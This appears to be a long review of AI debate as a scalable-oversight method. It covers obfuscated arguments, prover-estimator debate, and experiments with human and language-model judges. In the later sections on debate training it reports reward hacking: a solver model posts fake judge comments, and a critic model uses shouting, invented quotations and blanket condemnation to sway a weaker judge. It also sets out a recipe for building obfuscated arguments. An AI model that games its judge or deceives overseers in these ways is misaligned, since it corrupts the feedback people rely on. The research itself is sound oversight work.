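Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team devised two substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer from their opponent can go back to the relevant round and replay the debate from there, knowing the answer. In the other, each debater has a partner who leaves the room and later answers the question knowing only what had happened up to the relevant point. The team had not yet tried the version with partners when they described it, and the version with replays requires the liar to act in good faith. They thought cross-examination helped in practice but gave no counts. The UK AI Security Institute has since called for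 a replication.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, published in December 2020, described changes to the rules that dealt with several more problems.

| Problem | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing what to discuss next costs a debater some of their score |
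| A debater claims 99.99% certainty when 98% is right, and looks better 98% of the time | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |
| The debate turns into an argument about what the question means | Somebody who doesn't see the debate answers questions about the wording |

### Obfuscated arguments

None of these changes helped when the honest debater couldn't find the flaw in an argument. Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She believed that without friction both had to squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the Bernoulli principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say where. Under the rules,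 an argument counts as correct if nobody can show a flaw in it.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with very large numbers. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding any of its factors, and for some numbers nobody knows a practical way to find the factors. Suppose a liar says that such a number is prime because it has no factors below a certain size and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If they guess, the liar splits the chosen range again, and the honest debater has to guess again.

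They didn't expect this example to fool a judge in practice. The honest debater could explain that factors are very hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They were more worried because they seemed able to construct similar arguments, without such an obvious sign of trouble, for every physics question they had been studying. The method is roughly this:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
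2. Choose a claim that would support the answer but that, if the answer is wrong, has about an even chance of being true.
3. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Defend each of those two statements in the same way, and repeat.

In formal logic the method works exactly. Let F be the false answer and A a statement that is equally likely to be true or false. The liar asserts "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the second statement is false. If A is false, the first statement is false and the second is true, because logicians count any implication with a false first part as true. So exactly one of the two is false, and anybody who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The liar can split each statement in the same way with a new unknown. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and still only one is false.

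Even a judge who never makes a mistake about a single statement can't solve this problem. The honest debater has to guess which of the 1,024 statements to dispute, and the guess is wrong 1,023 times out of 1,024. The judge then correctly rules that the disputed statement is true, and the liar wins. The judge would have to check more than 900 different statements to have a 90% chance of finding the flaw.

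The judge could instead reject every argument that is too long to check, but then honest arguments would often lose. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments about physics, and each already had about 30 claims. In both the honest and the obfuscated case, one debater says that every step looks right and the other says that there must be a mistake somewhere. The honest arguments also required very fine judgement. The debaters' probabilities for the final claims were never further apart than about 100% and 96%, and a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

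To get better judges, the team recruited people through another online service and kept only those who got all five questions right on a short test of attention and critical reasoning. Recruits also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them. This screening excluded careless judges, but it couldn't give the debaters knowledge that neither of them had, and neither would using the "superjudges" Irving and Askell hoped to find.

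An honest debater may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to explain why to a layperson. A physicist may sense from experience that an approach will go wrong, but have no chain of steps that a judge could check. Barnes and Christiano thought this was a serious limit. If the debaters have only polynomial time, debate can be trusted only on problems in MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also make random choices. In the 2018 theory, a judge with a single adviser can already solve problems in NP, so debate would lose most of its theoretical advantage over one adviser.

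The evidence that obfuscated arguments are common is weaker than the evidence that they exist. Barnes and Christiano wrote the physics examples themselves and hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes wrote that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence so that one mistake would not invalidate the whole argument. She also thought the method for constructing obfuscated arguments might not work for every false claim.

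Experiments with people revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments, but it comes from the debaters' limits, not the judge's psychology. Barnes and Christiano began looking for ways to trust what a model has learned from data without a debate about each case, and they thought theory or machine learning experiments would probably be better for this than experiments with people. Buhl and colleagues list good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements for debate. Social scientists can help mostly with the human input.

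### Prover-estimator debate

The doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids the problem, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the honest opponent's task from finding the flaw to estimating how likely each claim is to be true.

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and divides the case for it into subclaims.
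2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She then divides that subclaim into smaller ones, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
4. If Bob's new probabilities don't fit his earlier one, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the error and loses if she predicted the opposite.
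5. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the scoring compares Bob's probability with the verdict. Later rounds count for more.

Suppose Alice's answer is wrong and depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He then gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but says there is no chance that all ten are true, which fits his view that the answer is wrong. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, and the judge rules on it. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

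However, a dishonest Bob can use the same trick. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still say that one of them is false. He is completely wrong about Alice's answer but only 10 percentage points wrong about each subclaim, so she gains little by exposing him. But if any six of the ten subclaims were instead enough to support her answer, Bob would have to say that at least five were false to reject it, and his probabilities would be wrong by at least 50 points on average.

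The protocol therefore assumes that an honest Alice can find a stable argument, one in which small errors about the subclaims cause only small errors about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. In the example, ρ is 10 when the answer needs all ten subclaims and 2 when it needs any six. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With three levels, ignoring constant factors, the argument that needs all ten subclaims takes about 1,000 debates and the one that needs any six takes about 8.

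If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even when she is right. This keeps false answers from winning, but it could make debate useless for many questions. Mathematical proofs, for example, typically need every step to be correct. Scientific conclusions that rest on many separate studies are more promising, provided the studies are independent. Barnes wrote in the 2025 discussion that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She had wanted to distinguish honest arguments that are long and fragile from obfuscated ones, and the protocol rejects both.

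The theorem also requires Alice to know the answers to her own subclaims, and it assumes that the human verdict in the last round is correct. Brown-Cohen and Irving assume that Bob has roughly the same abilities as Alice, as he would if both were copies of one model. The computing power the proof allows Bob rises very steeply with the number of subclaims in each round. With ten, one factor in the formula is 2³⁰, or about a billion. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an early version of the proof.

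There seems to be no published test of the protocol with people. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tried it with small language models, using questions about long passages and a stronger model in place of the human judge. Training largely failed. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover hardly changed its behaviour, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim it was defending. The models were probably too weak for the task, and the debates were too short to include much obfuscation, so the result is weak evidence about whether the protocol would work with capable debaters. In 2025, Irving hoped for more debate experiments with people, and thought that most studies since the original proposal had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted such experiments to use well-trained judges and to demand very high accuracy, as hers had, instead of a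 statistically significant improvement.

### Ought and arguments seen one step at a time

Ought studied what it called factored cognition, the question of when a group of people can complete a complex thinking task if each person sees only a small part of it. The question matters for debate because a judge who rules on the last small claim also sees very little of the whole argument. It matters even more for Christiano's related proposal to train AI systems by breaking hard questions into easier ones.

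In January 2020, Ought reported an experiment in which researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was plausible. The researchers then combined these judgements to decide whether the whole argument was valid. Ought called this factored evaluation. There was no opponent to choose which step to attack, so the method relied on people noticing bad steps by themselves.

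Without any supporting argument, evaluators did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. With one or two levels of argument, they did better than chance in a range of settings, because some arguments for false claims contained a step that looked implausible even in isolation. Ought called the analysis exploratory and warned that its methods had limitations. The result shows that people can catch some bad arguments by spotting an implausible step, but it does not reliably estimate how many.

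Small error rates would add up in longer arguments, as they do in a debate with 50 claims. If evaluators wrongly rejected 10% of good steps, and one rejection was enough to reject an argument, they would accept a valid seven-step argument only 48% of the time. A participant who sees only one step also can't notice that a word has changed its meaning since the previous step, a trick that OpenAI's dishonest debaters used with the iceberg. Obfuscated arguments would be less of a problem in Ought's experiment because people looked at every step, but people can do that only when the argument is short.

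Ought later turned to building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. The published experiment doesn't explain this decision, since its results were neither a clear failure nor a clear success. Part of the reason may have been that language models had begun to do some of the small tasks for which Ought had needed people. On the LessWrong forum, a reader of Owain Evans's post announcing the results asked what had happened to the work and what that implied about whether safety methods of this kind could succeed. The experiment used short arguments about film reviews, so it could not have settled whether such methods can succeed.

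## Experiments with human judges, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI's team looked for debates that went wrong and reported no accuracy figures. Several later studies measured how often human judges answered correctly. Most took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mainly old science-fiction stories. The first two studies found that reading arguments for both sides didn't help people, while two later ones found that debate helped a good deal. The studies probably disagree mostly because they compared debate with different baselines.

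### Arguments for readers in a hurry

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for the right answer to each question and for a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a bigger one if that answer was wrong.

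One question is about what an alien spaceship that is carrying off some people mainly cares about. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters, whom the story never mentions. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that this demand was typical of bounty hunters.

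The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. They did the task in three versions, with different questions in each. On the half or so of questions whose wrong answer met both of the researchers' tests for being tempting, the workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with the quotations and the arguments. The three versions ranked in the same order on the other questions. In a survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after being misled.

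Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments were of little use because neither side had answered the other. Their second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), therefore added a round of counter-arguments. To get better judges, the team hired 32 people, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain.

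When the bonuses made it worth answering only if a judge was at least 60% sure, judges were right 72.2% of the time after reading the arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% with the quotations alone. When the bonuses required 75% certainty, judges abstained more often, and the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%. The arguments had no statistically significant effect in either case. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain this, since the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and found that at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the other side.

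But judges who saw no arguments still had the quotations that the opposing writers had chosen, so the second study tested only whether the writers' arguments added anything to those quotations. In the first study, the quotations themselves did help.

### Help from an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues gave people an assistant they could question, rather than finished arguments. They used sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It requires a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary people try to get good answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts then check the result. In this experiment, an answer key replaced the experts.

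Five participants answered questions from school, university and professional exams, and five others answered QuALITY questions with a limit of five minutes per question. Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and another 100 without it. Each question had four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
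| Assistant alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the assistant | 78% | 86% |

These figures leave out two participants, one from each group, who scored 84% and 89% without help. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because the design assumes that participants lack knowledge or skill that the model has. Including them would have raised the average scores without help to about 63% and 57%, so the assistant's benefit would probably have looked smaller.

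Participants developed sensible ways of checking the assistant. They asked it for a quotation that contained the answer, then looked for the quotation in the story. On exam questions, they restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. They also learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. These checks worked well with an assistant that made mistakes but had no instructions to deceive. A dishonest assistant could choose genuine but misleading quotations and keep its answers consistent.

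The participants also became overconfident. Their combined vote reached 99% confidence, the maximum the scoring allowed, on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but was right on only 81% of those.

### Debates between people at New York University

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge altogether and used people as debaters. Their 19 participants took turns debating and judging. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years of experience in Jewish legal argument. A debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge could question both debaters after each round and decided when to stop. Liars often take longer to write, so the software withheld both debaters' latest statements from the judge until both were ready.

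Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference had a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The true difference could plausibly be from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take about 260 sessions of each kind. The p-value was also calculated as if the sessions were independent, although many shared a judge or a story.

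The judges' scores show another advantage of debate. A judge who gave the right answer a probability p, and who had chosen to continue t times, scored

log₂(p) − 0.05t.

A judge who says 50% immediately scores −1. Before any penalty for continuing, a judge who gives the right answer 90% scores about −0.15, while one who gives it 10% scores −3.3. The scoring rewards judges for reporting how sure they are. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so consultancy judges would have done better to say 50% immediately. The penalty for continuing accounts for only about 0.2 of the −1.24, which means confident mistakes cancelled out nearly all the benefit of being right 74% of the time. Debate judges could be overconfident too. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

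A dishonest human consultant fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had no way of finding the passage that would have exposed the lie. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage. Judges got only about 25 debates wrong, and those errors had other causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater missed useful evidence, and in 33%, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anybody could reply.

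The two best judges judged 36 debates between them and were right in every one. Two judges with an ordinary 84% success rate would have about a 0.2% chance of doing this, but a perfect record is much less surprising when the two are picked afterwards as the best of 19. They may have been the "superjudges" Irving and Askell hoped for, or they may have been partly lucky.

Michael and colleagues also tried the language model GPT-4 as debater and as consultant. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, so having an opponent made no detectable difference. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers, and judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). As a debater it kept repeating itself, and 35% of what it quoted had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for people.

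### Debates between language models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, and made it more persuasive by having it write 16 versions of its argument for every turn. A model that hadn't seen the story then picked the version most likely to persuade the judge. Debates lasted three rounds. Debaters had 150 words per argument and consultants had 300, so that judges would read the same amount in both formats. As in the earlier debates, software marked which quotations were genuine.

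The human part of the main test had 47 questions and 953 judgements. The next table compares its results with those of Michael and colleagues, which are in the first two rows.

| Debaters or consultant | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

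In the last column, the judge saw only the question and the two answers, with no story and no arguments. The 60% for people comes from a separate run with 24 other questions, so their gain of 28 points from debate is approximate. The language model also gained 28 points from debate, but it started lower. People and the model differed more in consultancy, where people gained about 18 points and the model only 6. People seem to have been better than the model at resisting a single dishonest adviser, so results with model judges may not apply to people.

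Khan and colleagues also tested how judge accuracy changes as debaters become more persuasive. When the judge was a model, more persuasive debaters made it more accurate, because arguments for the right answer improved more than arguments for the wrong one. More persuasive consultants made it less accurate. A smaller test with human judges gave a similar result for debate, since they were less accurate when weaker models debated. Irving and Askell's threshold model predicts this pattern for judges who are good enough. But choosing the best of 16 arguments, as the study did, exploits a judge's weaknesses much less than training the debaters would. The models' earlier training had also inclined them towards honesty, and they often conceded when assigned the wrong answer.

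One question that Irving and Askell had set out for social scientists was whether researchers can tell good judges from bad. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through a company that supplies annotators and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. This method doesn't need known answers, so developers could use it on questions nobody has settled, but judges who all make the same mistake also agree with one another.

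The other question was whether people judge better in groups. Combining up to six verdicts on the same question, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. If errors were fully independent, a simple majority of five judges with 88% accuracy would be right almost 99% of the time, so the judges seem to have made mostly different mistakes on these questions. But there were 47 questions, so each one changes the accuracy by about two percentage points, and nobody had trained the debaters to find mistakes that all the judges share.

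### Why debate began to help

Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why they had found a benefit from debate where Parrish and colleagues had not. In the newer experiment, judges couldn't see the story, could continue the debate for as long as they wanted, and could ask questions. Some evidence from Khan and colleagues makes the last two less likely to explain the difference.

Human judges in that study were equally accurate whether or not they could talk to the debaters. Longer debates didn't help model judges, who did best after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found that model judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. People may benefit more from longer debates, because many of the mistakes at New York University came from stopping early. Interaction may also matter more when the debaters are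 people. In early trials at the university where judges couldn't talk to the debaters, honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been, and judges stayed confused about basic points.

Better judges and genuine quotations can't explain much of the change either. The judges in the second 2022 study were carefully selected and saw genuine quotations whether or not they saw the arguments, but the study still found no benefit from the arguments.

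Hiding the story from judges probably explains much of the difference in results. In 2022, judges could search the story themselves, and with the quotations to guide them, they were already right about three quarters of the time. At New York University, where the story was hidden, judges nearly always began at about 50%, which left much more room for debate to help.

Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help people who already have quotations from both sides. The later studies instead compared debate with a single adviser who is wrong half the time, and neither gave human judges the quotations alone. Khan and colleagues did give a model judge the quotations alone, and it was more accurate than when it also had the arguments, because free prose helped the side with the wrong answer. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

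These results could therefore all be true. Two opponents who look for evidence against each other may greatly help a judge, while their prose around that evidence adds little or does harm. An experiment could test this by giving some human judges the full debates and others only the debaters' quotations. If the second group did as well, debaters should perhaps say less and quote more, at least on subjects where a quotation can settle the question.

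### Hidden facts and real differences in skill

A judge who can't see the story lacks information but can understand any line they are shown. This is a fair model of some real situations, since an AI system may have read thousands of documents that its supervisor has no time to read, and the supervisor may only need to see the right paragraph. At New York University, debaters revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, so judges were not simply reading the whole story piece by piece.

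As Kenton and colleagues objected, a hidden text is a poor model of a system that reasons better than its supervisor. Questions about short stories are also unlikely to produce obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues didn't find such arguments to be a significant problem, but their questions were much less suited to long chains of reasoning than OpenAI's physics puzzles.

Evidence from a story is also unusually easy to check. Everything in the story is true by definition, and software can confirm that a quotation is real. Khan and colleagues pointed out that without this confirmation, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. In science, a genuine quotation may come from a paper that is wrong. The truth may have little advantage of its own if judges can't check anything and hear only one side. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*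 (2026) found that in conversations with a single language model, true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who weren't confident to begin with.

In 2024, researchers at New York University tried to create a difference in skill between judges and language models by using judges who were not programmers. The judges saw a short program and an input, and had to decide which of two outputs the program would produce. In a debate, two models argued for opposing answers, and in a consultancy, one model argued for one of the two answers. The judges could search the web. The team ran two pilots, each with 10 debates and 10 consultancies. The five judges had previously worked on the experiments of Khan and colleagues.

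In the first pilot, the programs were easy and GPT-4 Turbo argued badly for wrong answers. One program counted how many sentences in the text "Hello world" began with the word "I". The correct answer was 0, but the model had to defend 1, and it claimed that the greeting met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical sense. Another time, a debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. Judges could also work through some of the programs themselves, so they depended on the models less than the design required.

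The second pilot used harder programs and another model, Claude 3 Opus, which would refuse to take part unless the team removed any hint of lying from its instructions. The models made too many mistakes on these programs, whichever side they were on; for example, one consultant insisted that 14 was less than 5.

The researchers stopped because they couldn't produce a persuasive liar. Judges caught dishonest consultants so easily that they didn't need an opponent to expose the lies, and the team did not count the outcome as evidence against debate. Irving and Askell had worried in 2019 that people would be worse liars than machines, but five years later the models available to researchers lied less convincingly than undergraduate debaters. Newer models might do better, since those that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026 were more persuasive than champion debaters, though on matters of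 opinion rather than falsehoods about code.

### Who the judges were, and what the tasks left out

The studies after the first one in 2022 had few judges: 16 in the second, eight in the results of Bowman and colleagues, at most 19 at New York University, 21 in the study of Khan and colleagues, and five in the code pilots. Collecting more verdicts from the same people gives a better estimate of how well those people judge, but little information about anyone else. The 953 judgements in Khan and colleagues' main test come from only 21 people and 47 questions.

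The judges were also unrepresentative of the general public. At New York University, six of the participants were running the study, and most of the others were trained debaters who knew from experience how a liar would argue. The results are still relevant because developers could also select and train their judges, but they are evidence about what a small, motivated group can do. It is unclear whether anyone could find the tens of thousands of such judges that training a model might require.

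The next table rates the studies against Irving and Askell's nine requirements for a good task. Some of the ratings are matters of judgement.

| Requirement | Written arguments, 2022 | Unreliable assistant, 2022 | Human debates, 2023 | Model debates, 2024 | Code pilots, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenters know the right answer | Mostly, though some questions were open to interpretation | Yes | Mostly, though debaters found about 10% of answers arguable | Mostly | Yes |
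| The wrong answer is plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the models' hands |
| Debaters know more than the judge | Partly, since judges could search the story | Partly | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
| A complete proof is longer than the debate | Usually | No debate | Yes, the team excluded questions that a sentence or two could settle | Usually | Not for easy programs |
| The judge can check some facts | Yes | Yes for stories, hardly for exams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
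| Debaters have no "tells" | Mostly | No debate | Mostly | Partly, because the models were reluctant liars | No |
| Questions, judges and debaters are plentiful | Yes in the first study, less so in the second | Few people | Few people | Few judges | Few judges |
| The task involves known biases (optional) | No | No | No | No | No |
| The task is realistic (ideally) | No | Yes | No | Partly, because the debaters were AI systems | Yes |

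The two debate studies with positive results met most of the requirements for an interpretable experiment, which is a real advance on OpenAI's cat-and-dog game. But none of the studies set out to test a known bias. Michael and colleagues noted that their judges had no strong opinion at the start of a debate, and that results might differ for political or ethical questions. Few people have feelings about questions concerning a fictional alien spaceship, so these experiments couldn't show what happens when a dishonest debater tells judges something they already want to believe.

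## Language models in place of human judges

The human debates at New York University were "a fairly intensive many-month effort", according to an NYU presentation (2023), but they produced too few sessions to measure the benefit of debate precisely. Language models give verdicts much faster. In one study, Carro and colleagues collected 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models. After 2023, most debate experiments used a language model as judge, usually one weaker than the debaters, to represent a person supervising a more capable system.

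Model judges also give experimenters more control. A person who has judged one debate about a question may remember the answer, but a model can judge the same question under several sets of rules with no memory of the earlier debates. Experimenters can also weaken the judge, for instance by stopping it from reasoning before it answers.

Cost matters most when researchers use debate to train models, as the 2018 proposal intended. In one 2026 experiment, each training step took 512 debates, so a 100-step run took 51,200 debates and cost about $250 in computing. A person who spent 15 minutes judging each debate would need 12,800 hours, more than six years of full-time work. The tasks are also getting longer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the blog post that accompanies their team's paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt at a task can run to millions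 of tokens, the word fragments that models process. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read.

### Weaker models judging stronger ones

In 2023, a team at Anthropic trained debaters and a judge together, all versions of its model Claude 2. Each debater wrote one argument about a story that the judge could not see. The debater whose answer the judge preferred got a reward, and the other got an equal penalty. The judge learned from the correct answers. On 500 questions kept out of training, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without any arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the arguments added about 6 points before training and 11 points after it. But stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. They would have to for debate to keep working with more capable systems. The team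 listed experiments with human judges among its next steps.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used the same kind of question and assigned each debater the wrong answer half the time. Its model judges did become more accurate as the debaters trained.

In both experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also includes tasks where the judge had access to all the information, including mathematics, coding and logic tasks. On these, debate didn't consistently make judges more accurate than they were alone, and its advantage over consultancy was smaller.

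Oversight also gets harder as the gap in ability between judge and debaters widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a study by Engels and colleagues (2025) of nested oversight, in which each model supervises a somewhat stronger one. The study used four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, finding backdoors in code, and a war game. It measured ability with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. For a given difference in rating, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the stronger model improved. A good result with a slightly weaker judge may therefore not hold for a much weaker one.

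Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem, using 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles. One model solved a problem and defended its solution. In debate, another copy of the model said whether it agreed and why, while consultancy had no critic. No model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, unlike in earlier studies, where randomly assigning the answer to defend made consultancy a weak baseline.

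The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score. The score averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater's success alone | Judge's success alone | Effect of the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
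| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. Neither was true of the two pairings that didn't benefit, where judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain these results, because on code the critic helped where that difference was smallest and didn't help where it was largest. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The gain on code also fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

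Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped the judge from approving wrong answers, reducing the rate of such mistakes by 7 to 10 percentage points. In training, approving a wrong answer would reinforce the mistake. But Elasky and colleagues trained no models, so their debaters couldn't learn to exploit the judge.

### Debate as a source of training rewards

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained the debaters. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is RLHF with a model in place of the human raters. The experiment, at Google DeepMind, used difficult mathematics problems.

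1. Alice, a language model, writes a solution.
2. Bob, the same model in a different role, criticises it within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. A weaker model, which never changes during training, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

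Kenton and colleagues compared training Alice through debate with training her alone against the same judge, and with training her on the known answers. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the known answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers, but the gain was only about two percentage points, based on four runs with debate and three without.

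The more important difference appeared after Alice's accuracy peaked. Without Bob, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, but training with Bob kept her accuracy close to its peak. On a task without known answers, developers couldn't see when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

Without Bob, Alice learned judge hacking, or winning approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. She inserted comments into her solutions written as if by the judge or Bob. She did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

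Bob, who critiques Alice's solutions, also hacked the judge. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy collapsed in such runs. Even with a limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the debaters. But a short word limit may prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error.

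In another test, they rewarded Bob for the truth instead of for defeating Alice. He learned to classify her answers as right or wrong reasonably well, but when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct classification, he improved only slowly. Irving and Askell had wanted to know whether human judges would also be hard to convince of the truth.

A second team ran a similar experiment on easier problems, and its critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. The judge then rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when no reply was possible. The solutions still kept improving, and with a weak judge they improved more than they did without a critic. These results come from one run of each version. Kenton and colleagues note that the other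 team's model could already solve most of the problems, which probably led the team to limit how long the model could reason.

The solutions could improve while the verdicts got worse because Alice learns to give right answers as long as they earn more than wrong ones. If a harsh judge accepts 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, she still does better by being right. But if a judge rewards a trick more than a right answer, she will learn the trick. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only her first answer after training, so it wouldn't matter if Bob lied, provided his attacks made her more accurate. Judge accuracy, which experiments with people usually measure, is therefore an incomplete measure of whether debate training works.

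It is also unclear how much Bob's training contributes. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, an untrained critic was no more helpful than no critic. They also cite an experiment in which adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. If an untrained critic is good enough, developers could leave Bob untrained and avoid giving him any incentive to hack the judge.

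### From model judges to human judges

A result with a model judge applies to people only if models and people have similar weaknesses, or if the rules being tested help both. Experiments have already found differences between them. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, people resisted a single dishonest adviser much better than a model did. Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate but did not improve weaker models by a comparable amount in most settings.

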